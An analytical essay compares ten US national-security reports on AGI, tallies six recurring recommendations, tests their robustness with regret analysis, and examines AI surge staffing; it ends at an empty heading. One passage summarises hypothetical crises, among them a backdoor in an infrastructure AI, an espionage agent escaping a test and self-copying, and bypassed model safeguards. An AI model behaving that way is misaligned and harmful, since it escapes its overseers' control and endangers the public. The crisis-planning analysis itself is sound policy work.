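# Recommendations that recur across national-security reports on AGI: what they are and whether they are robust

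## Which measures keep recurring, and in which reports?

Since late 2024, many reports have examined what very advanced AI would mean for national security. Think tanks wrote most of them, and consultancies and official commissions wrote the rest. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The writers disagree about whether AGI is close, who should build it, and whether China is a rival to beat or a party to bargain with, but six recommendations recur: AI experts in government, computing power under government control, a government capacity to test AI models, early state access to the newest models, protection of those models against theft, and funding for research into making AI controllable.

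This recurrence is odd, because advice normally follows from a forecast. A government that expects AGI in two years should not, on the face of it, need the same measures as one that expects it in thirty. The reports' own explanation is that these measures are worth taking even without a confident prediction about AI. Participants at the forum behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) called such steps "no-regrets" actions. Others might suspect that the measures are left over from older defence reports, that the same funders and staff spread them between institutes, or that they are worded too generally to fail.

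The recommendations do overlap, but less than the reports' reputation suggests. Of the ten reports sampled, no more than six clearly recommend any one measure, and two clearly recommend early access.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train, run and test AI. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. A government has early access when it uses or tests a model before general release. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A scenario set is a group of imagined futures that planners use together to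 test or inspire plans, as in the crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

Definitions of AGI vary. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, defines it as systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability across all or most cognitive domains. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which a system could achieve years before it met the Hoover definition. At the Federation's forum, one speaker defined AGI as scalable cognitive labour, another by its power to deceive governments, and a third as a system that automates AI research. Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore comes from differences in definition.

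### Ten reports and the futures they assume

The sampled documents date from December 2024 to August 2026. Each addresses the US government, treats AGI or comparably advanced AI as a security problem, and offers some advice. A few fit the "AGI-framed" label only loosely, since they write mainly about "frontier" or "advanced" AI.

Two of the ten reports describe a race that is already under way. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from a technology-policy non-profit, predicted that the next level of AGI would arrive within the year and set out how to win the race. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They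 argue that the United States has no lead until it secures the labs.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also write about superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They see a standoff rather than the race described in the first two reports. They argue that if any state tries to gain dominance, its rivals will sabotage the attempt.

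Other reports don't predict when AGI will arrive. Zelikow and colleagues take the prospect seriously but take no position on whether AGI is imminent or dangerous. Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI is plausible and its timing hotly debated. About 80 people attended the Federation's forum at the US Capitol in September 2025, where estimates ranged from this decade to twenty years off and some doubted whether the concept makes sense at all.

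The remaining four reports date from November 2025 or later, and all but one focus more on how government works. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), another CNAS report, covers what the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves undone. Rosen and Covino wrote *After Mythos* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in May 2026, after the AI company Anthropic judged the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) published 23 recommendations on what to do as AI companies automate their own research. The exception is *Superpowers and AGI*, from the same month, which assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and examines how the United States and China would then behave.

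### Who recommends what

The coding uses each document's summary and list of recommendations, or its running text if it has no list. "Recommended" means that the document asks the government, or a project the government backs, to adopt the measure, or presents it as a policy option. "Mentioned" means that the document raises the measure, or asks for something close to it, without proposing it outright. "Absent" means that the coded text does not contain the measure. For the two superintelligence studies, by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Harris and Harris, the coding covers only the summary and selected chapters, so it may understate what they recommend. For these two, "open" means that another chapter might contain the measure.

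| Report | Government AI talent | Government compute | Evaluation capacity | Early access | Weight security | Alignment and interpretability funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow and colleagues, Dec 2024 | recommended | mentioned | recommended | recommended | recommended | absent |
| Special Competitive Studies Project, Jan 2025 | mentioned | recommended | absent | absent | recommended | absent |
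| Mitre, Mar 2025 | mentioned | mentioned | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Apr 2025 | open | open | open | open | recommended | mentioned |
| Harris and Harris, Apr 2025 | mentioned | recommended | recommended | open | recommended | recommended |
| Egan and colleagues, Nov 2025 | recommended | absent | recommended | mentioned | absent | absent |
| Federation of American Scientists, Jan 2026 | mentioned | absent | recommended | absent | absent | recommended |
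| Rosen and Covino, May 2026 | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| IFP, Aug 2026 | recommended | recommended | recommended | mentioned | recommended | recommended |
| CNAS, Aug 2026 | absent | absent | mentioned | absent | absent | absent |
| **Recommended, of 10** | **4** | **4** | **6** | **2** | **6** | **4** |
| Mentioned | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
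| Absent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Evaluation capacity and weight security recur most often, with six reports recommending each. Four reports each recommend talent, compute and alignment funding, which is hard to call a consensus, and two recommend early access. The "mentioned" row matters most for talent because four reports call for officials who understand the technology, or for technical strategists near the president, but do not recommend that the government hire AI experts.

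Much of the pattern comes from two works. Rosen and Covino recommend all six measures and IFP recommends five, which together make up 11 of the 26 "recommended" marks. Of the other eight works, four recommend evaluation and four recommend weight security. Talent, compute and alignment funding are each recommended by two, and early access by one. Mitre and CNAS's China study recommend none of the six outright. Mitre did tell the senators' audience, in recorded remarks, that people in government must understand the technology and experiment with it on sufficient compute, but this advice is more about using AI than overseeing it.

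A report's type seems to predict which measures it backs better than the future it assumes does. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a work plan for federal agencies, backs two of the measures, while *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of great-power rivalry, backs none, though CNAS published both within nine months. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo and Harris and Harris both write as though AGI were close, but the memo proposes neither a testing body nor alignment funding, while Harris and Harris want both, inside a state-backed project.

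Several cells are judgement calls. The Federation of American Scientists presents its items as options for discussion that participants need not endorse, so a strict coder would downgrade both of its marks. Zelikow and colleagues hedge on weight security. They say more work is needed to assess the threat of theft, but find "a good argument" for protecting the weights of closed models too. Downgrading those three marks would leave evaluation and weight security at five and alignment funding at three.

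### One label, several proposals

The labels also make the reports seem to agree more than they do, most clearly on government compute. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants a world-class AGI cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general, so that the state can acquire AGI for its own purposes. Harris and Harris have in mind a secure one-gigawatt data centre to house a possible national project. Rosen and Covino want the Department of Energy to buy compute for running existing models, so that government researchers can do safety and security work. IFP asks for a small, very secure facility into which companies could move sensitive weights, and cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a first version. All four proposals get the same mark in the table, although the first two are for building AGI and the other two are for studying or guarding models that somebody else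 has built.

The reports also vary in how they would fund alignment research. Harris and Harris argue that the market gives companies little reason to pay for control methods that would still work on superintelligence, so the government must pay for much of this work. IFP would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, subsidise compute for alignment teams inside companies. Rosen and Covino would rely first on companies voluntarily pledging some of their own compute to safety research, and only then on the Department of Energy. The Federation recommends "targeted research on robustness, interpretability, and control" but doesn't specify an amount of funding.

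The later reports, at least, are more concrete about evaluation. IFP and Rosen and Covino both ask Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and IFP adds that it had earlier proposed a staff of 184. Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead the whole federal government on AI risk. All three support CAISI, but they read one another, and the shared budget figure is weak evidence that the two institutes reached it independently.

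Few reports recommend early government access to models, perhaps because circumstances changed faster for this measure than for any other. In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to know enough about the most advanced models to decide when to take extraordinary steps to secure them. Egan and colleagues asked only for a fallback plan that would make testing compulsory if voluntary arrangements failed. By August 2026, the government had a 30-day early access programme, which IFP mentioned in a footnote. Rosen and Covino had by then turned to models that companies use internally and may never release, which agreements about "pre-deployment" testing appear not to cover.

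### What a hand-picked sample can show

The ten reports were chosen by hand as prominent documents in an American debate, so the counts are weak evidence of how often security reports in general back a measure. The reports are also not all independent of each other, since CNAS published two of them and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-wrote two others. The table includes no British or Canadian reports, although *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian workshop report, is based on much the same concern. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI within five years.

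A deeper problem is that the table's six measures were chosen before the count, so it can show that a measure is rarer than its reputation suggests, but it cannot reveal a common measure that was left out. Contingency planning is one. Under the same coding rule, seven of the ten reports call for plans, playbooks or exercises to prepare for an AI crisis. Only the Special Competitive Studies Project, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Harris and Harris do not, though Harris and Harris at least raise the idea. Mitre and the CNAS China study, which endorse none of the six measures, both recommend it. Contingency planning has the strongest claim to be common ground among these reports, but it is also about the cheapest thing a government can do and the hardest to object to.

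### Where the same reports split

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider argument as polarised. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors disagree about whether the greater danger is the murky period before AGI or the race itself. Five proposals show the division most clearly. Each would require a government to act on a particular belief about the future, which the six recurring measures mostly do not.

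Two bodies have called for a **state-led crash programme**. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants several "moonshots" at once, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI a few weeks earlier. Harris and Harris spent a year working out how to secure such a project, and want parts of the groundwork to start whether or not it goes ahead. The Federation's panellists thought the idea infeasible and possibly counterproductive, because the original project was secret, centralised and government-run, while AI research is largely open, global and private. Zelikow and colleagues say it is too soon to judge. They want a defensive "base camp" first and would leave the push to the summit for later. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) neither supports nor opposes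 the idea. It analyses a scenario in which Washington has centralised development and proposes seven safety features for the project.

**Sabotage threats against rival projects.** Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for sole control of superintelligence invites attacks ranging from covert hacking of its training runs to strikes on its data centres. The Special Competitive Studies Project asks for presidential options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn on the United States. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, along with preparations to steal the technology if China gets there first. By contrast, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026)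 proposes a more resilient AI ecosystem in place of an all-out race. These positions also conflict with the previous proposal, an American Manhattan Project, which would be a target for sabotage if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how rivals respond.

The reports mostly either support **tighter chip controls** or do not mention them. IFP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Hendrycks and colleagues want controls, and CNAS asks in broad terms that American technology not aid Chinese AI. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI compute, and that stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment could raise the ratio well above 100. Rosen and Covino treat stronger controls as one possible response to a warning sign. Mitre and Egan and colleagues do not list them, and the Federation's panellists asked mainly that Washington consult its allies before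 disturbing the supply chain. Tighter chip controls therefore have four backers, as many as government compute. By that count alone, they could be classed as a recurring measure, and "contested" may be too strong.

**A deal with China.** IFP recommends using the official US–China dialogue to draft joint guidelines on fast-growing AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. CNAS wants diplomatic channels to discuss AGI, and Egan and colleagues would discuss incident response even with adversaries. Zelikow and colleagues would exclude China from their core defence coalition but welcome it into a wider suppliers' group. They are wary of arms-control analogies and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement. Harris and Harris like the idea of chips that let each side check on the other, but note that such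 chips do not yet exist. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes international cooperation on AGI security but not a deal with China.

**Slowing development.** In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. IFP proposes that the government define in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its staff and compute towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI. IFP does not argue that the threshold has been reached, and it thinks even paced research might advance faster than today's. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses cannot change the rivalry between states. Harris and Harris come closest to proposing a way to slow development during a race. Several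 leaders, each responsible for a different concern, would have to approve a risky training run, and do so quickly.

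## What would make a measure good in every scenario?

Supporters of the recurring measures say they are worth taking whatever happens. Planning theorists, many of them at RAND, have worked for decades on what would make that true.

### Planning without a forecast

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls uncertainty "deep" when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Advanced AI seems to meet all three conditions. IFP thinks fully automating AI research might speed up progress dramatically or only keep it on its present trend. Estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. People who agree on both points can still disagree about whether reaching AGI first would be beneficial or dangerous.

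The usual method of assigning each outcome a probability and picking the plan with the best average result works badly when nobody knows the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues instead look for a robust strategy, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. It must also do so by the standards of the different parties to the decision. A strategy that succeeds in every future, but only by the standards of people who put economic growth above everything else, doesn't meet this definition.

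Lempert and Popper recall that their procedure, robust decision making, came out of work that RAND began in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies. Analysts first list the actions available now, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and how these might be connected. A computer combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. The analysts study maps of the results and propose a strategy that looks robust, and the computer then searches for "breaking" scenarios in which it fails. The analysts can revise the strategy, or accept the risk knowing which futures they have decided not to worry about. In a trial on global sustainable development, no fixed strategy proved robust, so the analysts turned to strategies that change as information arrives.

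Writers on AGI use the word "robust" more often than they follow the procedure for testing robustness. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list several "robust-across-scenarios" investments for government: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. They argue that these investments build institutions rather than bet on a technology, and so should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some unfamiliar route. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much each investment would help in each scenario, and their scenarios differ mainly in date and technology. They also concede that on the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations may not mature in time. The government would then have paid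 for institutions it never got to use.

### Regret, with an invented example

Lempert and colleagues measure robustness by regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of a strategy in a given future is the gap between what it yields there and what the best available strategy would have yielded:

regret(strategy, future) = best payoff available in that future − payoff of the strategy in that future

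A strategy has zero regret in a future where it is the best choice, and regret is never negative. Savage's minimax-regret rule picks the strategy with the smallest maximum regret across all futures.

Suppose a government must choose between setting up an expert unit, launching a crash programme to build AGI first, making a deal with its main rival, and doing nothing. It considers four scenarios: AI progress is slow, a rival races ahead, an AI system goes rogue, or people misuse AI to cause serious harm. The payoffs below are invented and measured relative to doing nothing, with regrets in brackets.

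| Option | Slow progress | Rivalry | Rogue AI | Misuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert unit | −1 (1) | 3 (5) | 3 (6) | 4 (0) | **6** |
| Crash programme | −4 (4) | 8 (0) | −8 (17) | 0 (4) | 17 |
| Deal with the rival | −2 (2) | −4 (12) | 9 (0) | 2 (2) | 12 |
| Nothing | 0 (0) | 0 (8) | 0 (9) | 0 (4) | 9 |

In the rogue-AI scenario, the deal is the best choice and scores 9. The crash programme scores −8 because the government has sped up the dangerous system's development, so its regret is 9 − (−8) = 17. The expert unit ranks first because its maximum regret, 6, is the smallest. It is the best option only in the misuse scenario, and it wastes a little money in the slow-progress scenario.

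A committee that worried only about wasted money and a rival's lead might leave out the rogue AI and misuse scenarios. The largest regrets would then be 5 for the expert unit, 4 for the crash programme, 12 for the deal and 8 for doing nothing. The crash programme would become the best choice under the same rule because the scenarios had changed, even though its payoffs had not.

The choice of decision rule matters too. A very cautious government might ignore regret and pick the option whose worst payoff is least bad. With all four scenarios back in the table, that option is to do nothing, which never has a payoff below zero.

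Probabilities can still be useful at this stage. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. If each scenario's probability is varied in turn and the remainder is split evenly among the other three, the crash programme has a higher average payoff than the expert unit only when rivalry is more than about 55% likely. The deal beats the expert unit when rogue AI is more than about 36% likely, and doing nothing beats it when slow progress is more than about 77% likely. So, given these payoffs, somebody with good reason to be 70% sure of rivalry would be right to prefer the crash programme, and robustness would not be a reason for them to choose otherwise.

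Savage knew that minimax regret has faults, and Lempert and colleagues list several. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. In the example, the crash programme's score of 17 comes entirely from rogue AI, and it would still be 17 if the odds of rogue AI were one in a million. When a group uses the rule, a view counts the same however many people hold it, and participants can rig the result by lying about the weight they give to each future. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for a strategy with small regret over many futures and many sets of values, then examine where it does badly, rather than applying the rule mechanically.

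### How much does the choice of scenarios matter in practice?

It is easy to engineer a reversal with four scenarios and four options, so real cases may not behave the same way. The best evidence comes from water management. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) considers a hypothetical town that pollutes a lake and must decide how much pollution to allow each year. It scores the same policies under different sets of scenarios. The robustness scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the policies changed relatively little, so the town would have made a similar decision whichever set it used.

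Other cases are less reassuring. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost when the range was wide. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues compared ways of searching for a robust solution, using a hypothetical dam in Australia and a lake in Italy. When the scenarios covered a wide range of conditions, the search method could also matter a lot, depending on which measure of robustness the analysts had chosen.

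The AI case probably resembles the airport more than the lake. The lake policies were all schedules of permitted pollution, whereas an expert unit and a crash programme are different kinds of measure and do well in different scenarios. AI planners also tend to work with few scenarios, so one omission can matter a great deal. In the water studies that McPhail and colleagues surveyed, sets of scenarios written as stories usually contained about three to nine, while computer-generated sets contained roughly 100 to 15,000. Lempert and colleagues consider too little diversity the most dangerous error in their method, and would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that turns out to matter. Governments have made this mistake before. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study, that 12 of the 15 US national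 emergency-planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

### No-regret, low-regret and option value

People who call a measure "no-regret" usually mean something weaker than zero regret in Savage's sense, which would require the measure to be the best choice in every scenario. No option in the example meets that standard. In business, *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, by Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, uses "no-regrets moves" for actions that pay off whatever happens, such as cutting costs. Climate policy has a stricter accounting test. Under the definition published by NAB, Vanuatu's climate advisory board, the benefits of a no-regrets option must at least equal its cost to society, excluding any benefit to the climate. The equivalent for AI would be a measure whose benefits at least equal its cost even if AGI never comes.

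In this report's terms, a no-regret measure leaves nobody worse off in any scenario considered. Doing nothing meets that standard in the example because it scores zero in every column, yet its largest regret is 9, so a no-regret measure can still be a bad choice. The expert unit loses a point if progress is slow, so it is only low-regret, meaning that it does little harm where it proves unnecessary. All six recurring measures use money or skilled staff that could be used elsewhere, so their supporters can reasonably claim at most that they are low-regret.

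Even measures that seem to have little downside need checking. Sarma and colleagues set out the case against preparing too eagerly for near-term AGI, which is that spending on speculative dangers takes resources away from present ones, and that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups or discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. They add that the familiar argument that being unprepared is far worse than being overprepared can justify almost any level of precaution.

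Option value is what a decision-maker gains by being able to choose later, with better information. Courtney and colleagues give the example of chemical companies that, unsure of a new technology, buy the right to license it within a set period instead of rebuilding their plants around it. The invented example gives a rough ceiling for this value. If all four scenarios are equally likely, choosing the expert unit now scores 2.25 on average. A government that could choose after learning which scenario it was in would score 0, 8, 9 or 4, an average of 5.25. That knowledge is therefore worth at most 3 points. In practice it should be worth less, since a crash programme that starts late may no longer score 8.

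IFP uses the phrase for its proposals on international cooperation. Preparing ways to verify how other countries use their AI chips doesn't commit a government to any agreement, but without them it may be unable to make one. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the IFP report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology, by some optimistic counts. Such preparation is a good candidate for option value because it requires little compared with what it might make possible. However, Lempert and colleagues warn that officials sometimes feign flexibility to put off hard choices.

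### Hedging and shaping

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan. RAND developed it for the US Army, and *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presented it as a tool for the uncertain years after the Soviet collapse. Planners list the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if they proved false, then identify which of these could fail within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, which are events that show it weakening. They also define shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

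Dewar illustrates the difference in a 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, with the example of someone who has a dinner date on Friday and an unreliable car. Getting the car repaired is shaping, while asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is hedging.

The recurring measures fit this scheme fairly well. American AI strategy assumes, among other things, that rivals cannot simply copy the leading models and that developers can control what they build. Weight security is a shaping action that helps keep the first assumption true, and alignment research does the same for the second. Evaluation and early access let officials watch for signposts. The government's own experts and compute are hedges, because they prepare it to act if it can no longer leave matters to companies.

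Dewar and colleagues also offer a way to decide which actions to take now. Planners can wait if a warning will come early enough for the action to take effect, or if they can act quickly once the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting at once. Most of the recurring measures seem to fall into this group. IFP expects that automated research could accelerate AI quickly and with little warning, and Sarma and colleagues point out that talent takes sustained effort to build up and computing infrastructure takes a long time to buy and build. But a crash programme also takes years, so it would fall into this group too. The test identifies urgent actions but doesn't establish whether they are worth the cost.

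### Do IFP's criteria test for robustness?

IFP's report of August 2026 comes closer than most to stating a standard. It proposes that any preparatory policy on automated AI research should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only those AI development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
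3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not set up a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Only the third criterion is plainly a test of robustness, and it covers just one scenario, in which the danger does not appear. Its wording is also lenient, since a measure passes if it has little downside, even if it achieves nothing. None of the criteria covers how much a measure would help if automated research did take off, or whether something else would help more. Doing nothing would pass or nearly pass. IFP argues separately for the usefulness of each proposal, so the criteria are best read as a limit on harm.

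The fourth and fifth criteria do implicitly address possible futures. A rule that binds only careful companies will fail in a race, and a powerful regulator is dangerous if the wrong people come to control it. The second criterion is more of a value judgement about the benefits of AI.

Fist and colleagues say they chose their criteria because they are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI research outweigh the downsides, fear that government will regulate badly, and worry that a political backlash could bring crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. Each criterion addresses an objection that somebody in Washington is likely to raise, so the criteria test for political acceptability at least as much as for robustness.

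That is less damning than it sounds, because Lempert and colleagues require a robust strategy to satisfy people with different values, and the criteria seriously address that half of the definition. Acceptability also matters in practice, since a measure that the next government abolishes won't do much good in any scenario.

A bigger problem is that IFP applies the criteria loosely. It presents all 23 of its recommendations as meeting them, including more electricity for AI, easier construction of data centres and tighter controls on chip exports. Building power capacity does not seem to target only dangerous AI development. Chip controls cost sellers and allies money immediately, and if automated research never takes off, the controls are low-regret only for those who want a larger lead over China for other reasons.

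### Other reasons why the measures might recur

Sarma and colleagues ask whether apparent agreement between forecasting models reflects a signal or shared blind spots. The same question applies to recurring recommendations. It has at least five possible answers, and each leads to a different prediction.

If the measures recur because they are robust, authors who assume opposite futures should arrive at them about equally often. People who work through scenarios without a list of measures should arrive at them too. It should also be possible to describe the futures in which each measure does badly, and these should be few or mild. Governments that have adopted a measure should have found it useful for problems its designers did not foresee.

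**Inheritance from older reports** would produce a different pattern. Dewar describes how the assumptions behind a successful organisation's plans become part of its routines, until they are forgotten and nobody challenges them. The assumptions behind policy advice may be forgotten in the same way. The same proposals should then appear, in much the same words, in reports that predate the interest in AGI and concern other threats. Measures with no precedent in ordinary defence policy should be rarer. The tally of ten reports is evidence against this last prediction, since alignment funding, which has no such precedent, is recommended as often as government AI talent. Copying may also be getting easier. Large language models did the primary drafting of Sarma and colleagues' report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. These models learn from existing text, so they might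 well reproduce a standard list.

If **shared funders and staff** explain the agreement, we would expect institutes with those ties to make the same proposals and outsiders not to. Funding records are the proper test, but two details count slightly against the simplest version of this explanation. CNAS's two reports back very different numbers of the six measures. The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, has proposed $50–100 million a year for CAISI, a range that includes IFP's figure of $84 million.

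A **common government audience** could lead authors who share nothing else to recommend the same measures. All ten reports address Washington, and people who want to influence officials propose things that officials can do, such as funding an office or commissioning tests. If this explains the agreement, reports for companies or other governments would recommend different measures. A report's type would also affect its recommendations more than the future it assumes, as it seemed to in the tally. When an administration changes, authors would keep the measures but rewrite the reasons for them.

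Finally, the **wording may be so general** that no scenario can contradict it. "Build technical expertise", for example, does not specify how many experts are needed, at what cost, or what they would do, so it is much harder to describe a future that would discredit it than one that would show a crash programme to have been a mistake. If this is why the reports agree, they should agree less once their authors commit to details, as happened with government compute.

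Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some of the evidence fits more than one. Defence planners may have kept recommending a measure for decades because it kept proving useful, so age alone doesn't show that a measure lacks robustness. If its supporters had kept recommending it after the original reason for it had gone, that would count against it.

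## Why put AI experts inside government, and can it keep them?

In the invented example, the expert unit had the smallest maximum regret, but its payoffs were for a unit that already existed and did its job. A real government has to recruit the experts and then keep them.

The argument for trying to bring AI experts into government is that they could help officials judge companies' claims. Without that expertise, officials have to take a company's word that a new model is too dangerous to release or safe enough to sell. That could hurt a government in very different futures. If progress is slow, it may buy systems that don't do what the seller promised. In a race, it may misjudge how far ahead a rival is, and after an accident or an attack it may not know which system to shut down.

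Even an expert who can't look inside a model still has to rely on the company's account of it. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit institute for machine-learning security. The institute counted 23 security risks inside frontier models, where the vendors manage them.

### Seven crises and eight kinds of expert

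The most detailed study of the problem is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has republished. It examines how the US government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks of an emergency, and describes seven crises that could plausibly happen in the next two to five years.

Two of the crises are military. In one, a company's model pieces together classified facts about spy satellites from public sources, and in the other, a Pentagon warning system issues unfounded alerts and skips the human checks. In the two cyber crises, a hostile state triggers a backdoor hidden in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, and an American AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and copies itself across networks. The other three involve biological or chemical harm. Hackers steal and publish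 the weights of a model that can help design biological agents, attackers bypass a model's safeguards and use it to create a pathogen, and a drug company's AI agent designs a poison and looks for people to put it in a reservoir.

The study works through the infrastructure case in detail, using a system that defends the power grid. Its operators must either leave a possibly compromised system running or fall back on weaker defences during an attack. The experts would examine the system's logs and decision patterns, try to find the backdoor and its trigger, develop ways to detect the same fault elsewhere, and design controls that let people override the system.

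The study sorts the experts into eight categories:

- basic safety research
- model evaluation and attack testing
- interactions between several AI systems
- engineering and hardware monitoring
- defence against attacks on models
- security of applications built on models
- data forensics
- risk governance

Model evaluators are listed as needed in all seven crises and safety researchers in six, while application security specialists are listed in none. A government that could hire only a few experts might reasonably start with evaluators.

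The crises can't show that experts would be useful in most futures, though, because one of the researchers' three criteria for choosing a crisis was that government-coordinated AI talent could substantially reduce the harm.

### The routes into government

The Institute for Law & AI doubts that permanent staff could meet these needs. It argues that hiring hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that the most current knowledge is outside government anyway. The cost argument seems weak. Three hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, several times the budget IFP wants for CAISI but small compared with American defence spending. Legal limits on pay are a harder obstacle, since federal salaries stop at six figures and top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or eight.

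Ordinary federal hiring ranks applicants in open competition. Direct-hire authority skips the ranking, but an agency may still have to advertise the post or get permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The institute considers three other routes more suitable for emergencies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets outside organisations lend staff to an agency for up to two years, extendable once. Agencies can also appoint temporary experts and consultants, or use Schedule A, which exempts OPM-approved types of post from competitive hiring.

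| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, but not companies | Anyone, including company staff | Usually anyone, depending on the post |
| Time to hire | Usually 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Potentially short, but internal reviews can cause delay | Weeks or months |
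| Who pays | The agency, the lender or both | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or the home employer | The agency, on the standard federal scale |
| Main limit | Each loan needs an agreement with the lender | Cannot do regular employees' work | Some posts allow only 30–60 or 130 days a year |

Even these faster routes have routinely taken three to six months, and security clearance adds more time. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to over a year. Only US citizens can get either clearance, which excludes many researchers at American labs, and past drug use can also be an obstacle. If the government first contacts an expert on the day of a crisis, the crisis could easily be over before the expert arrives.

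The institute's most ambitious remedy is therefore a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together, and call them up much as it does military reservists. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposes a similar "Tech Force Reserve", along with higher pay for technical staff, so the idea has support beyond specialist AI institutes. Agencies could also sign contracts that keep cleared company staff on call. Before any of this, the institute wants agencies to list the AI experts they already employ. No complete list of cleared AI security specialists exists, and in 2023 government auditors found that the Department of Defense had trouble identifying its own AI workforce.

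### The cuts of 2025 and the Tech Force

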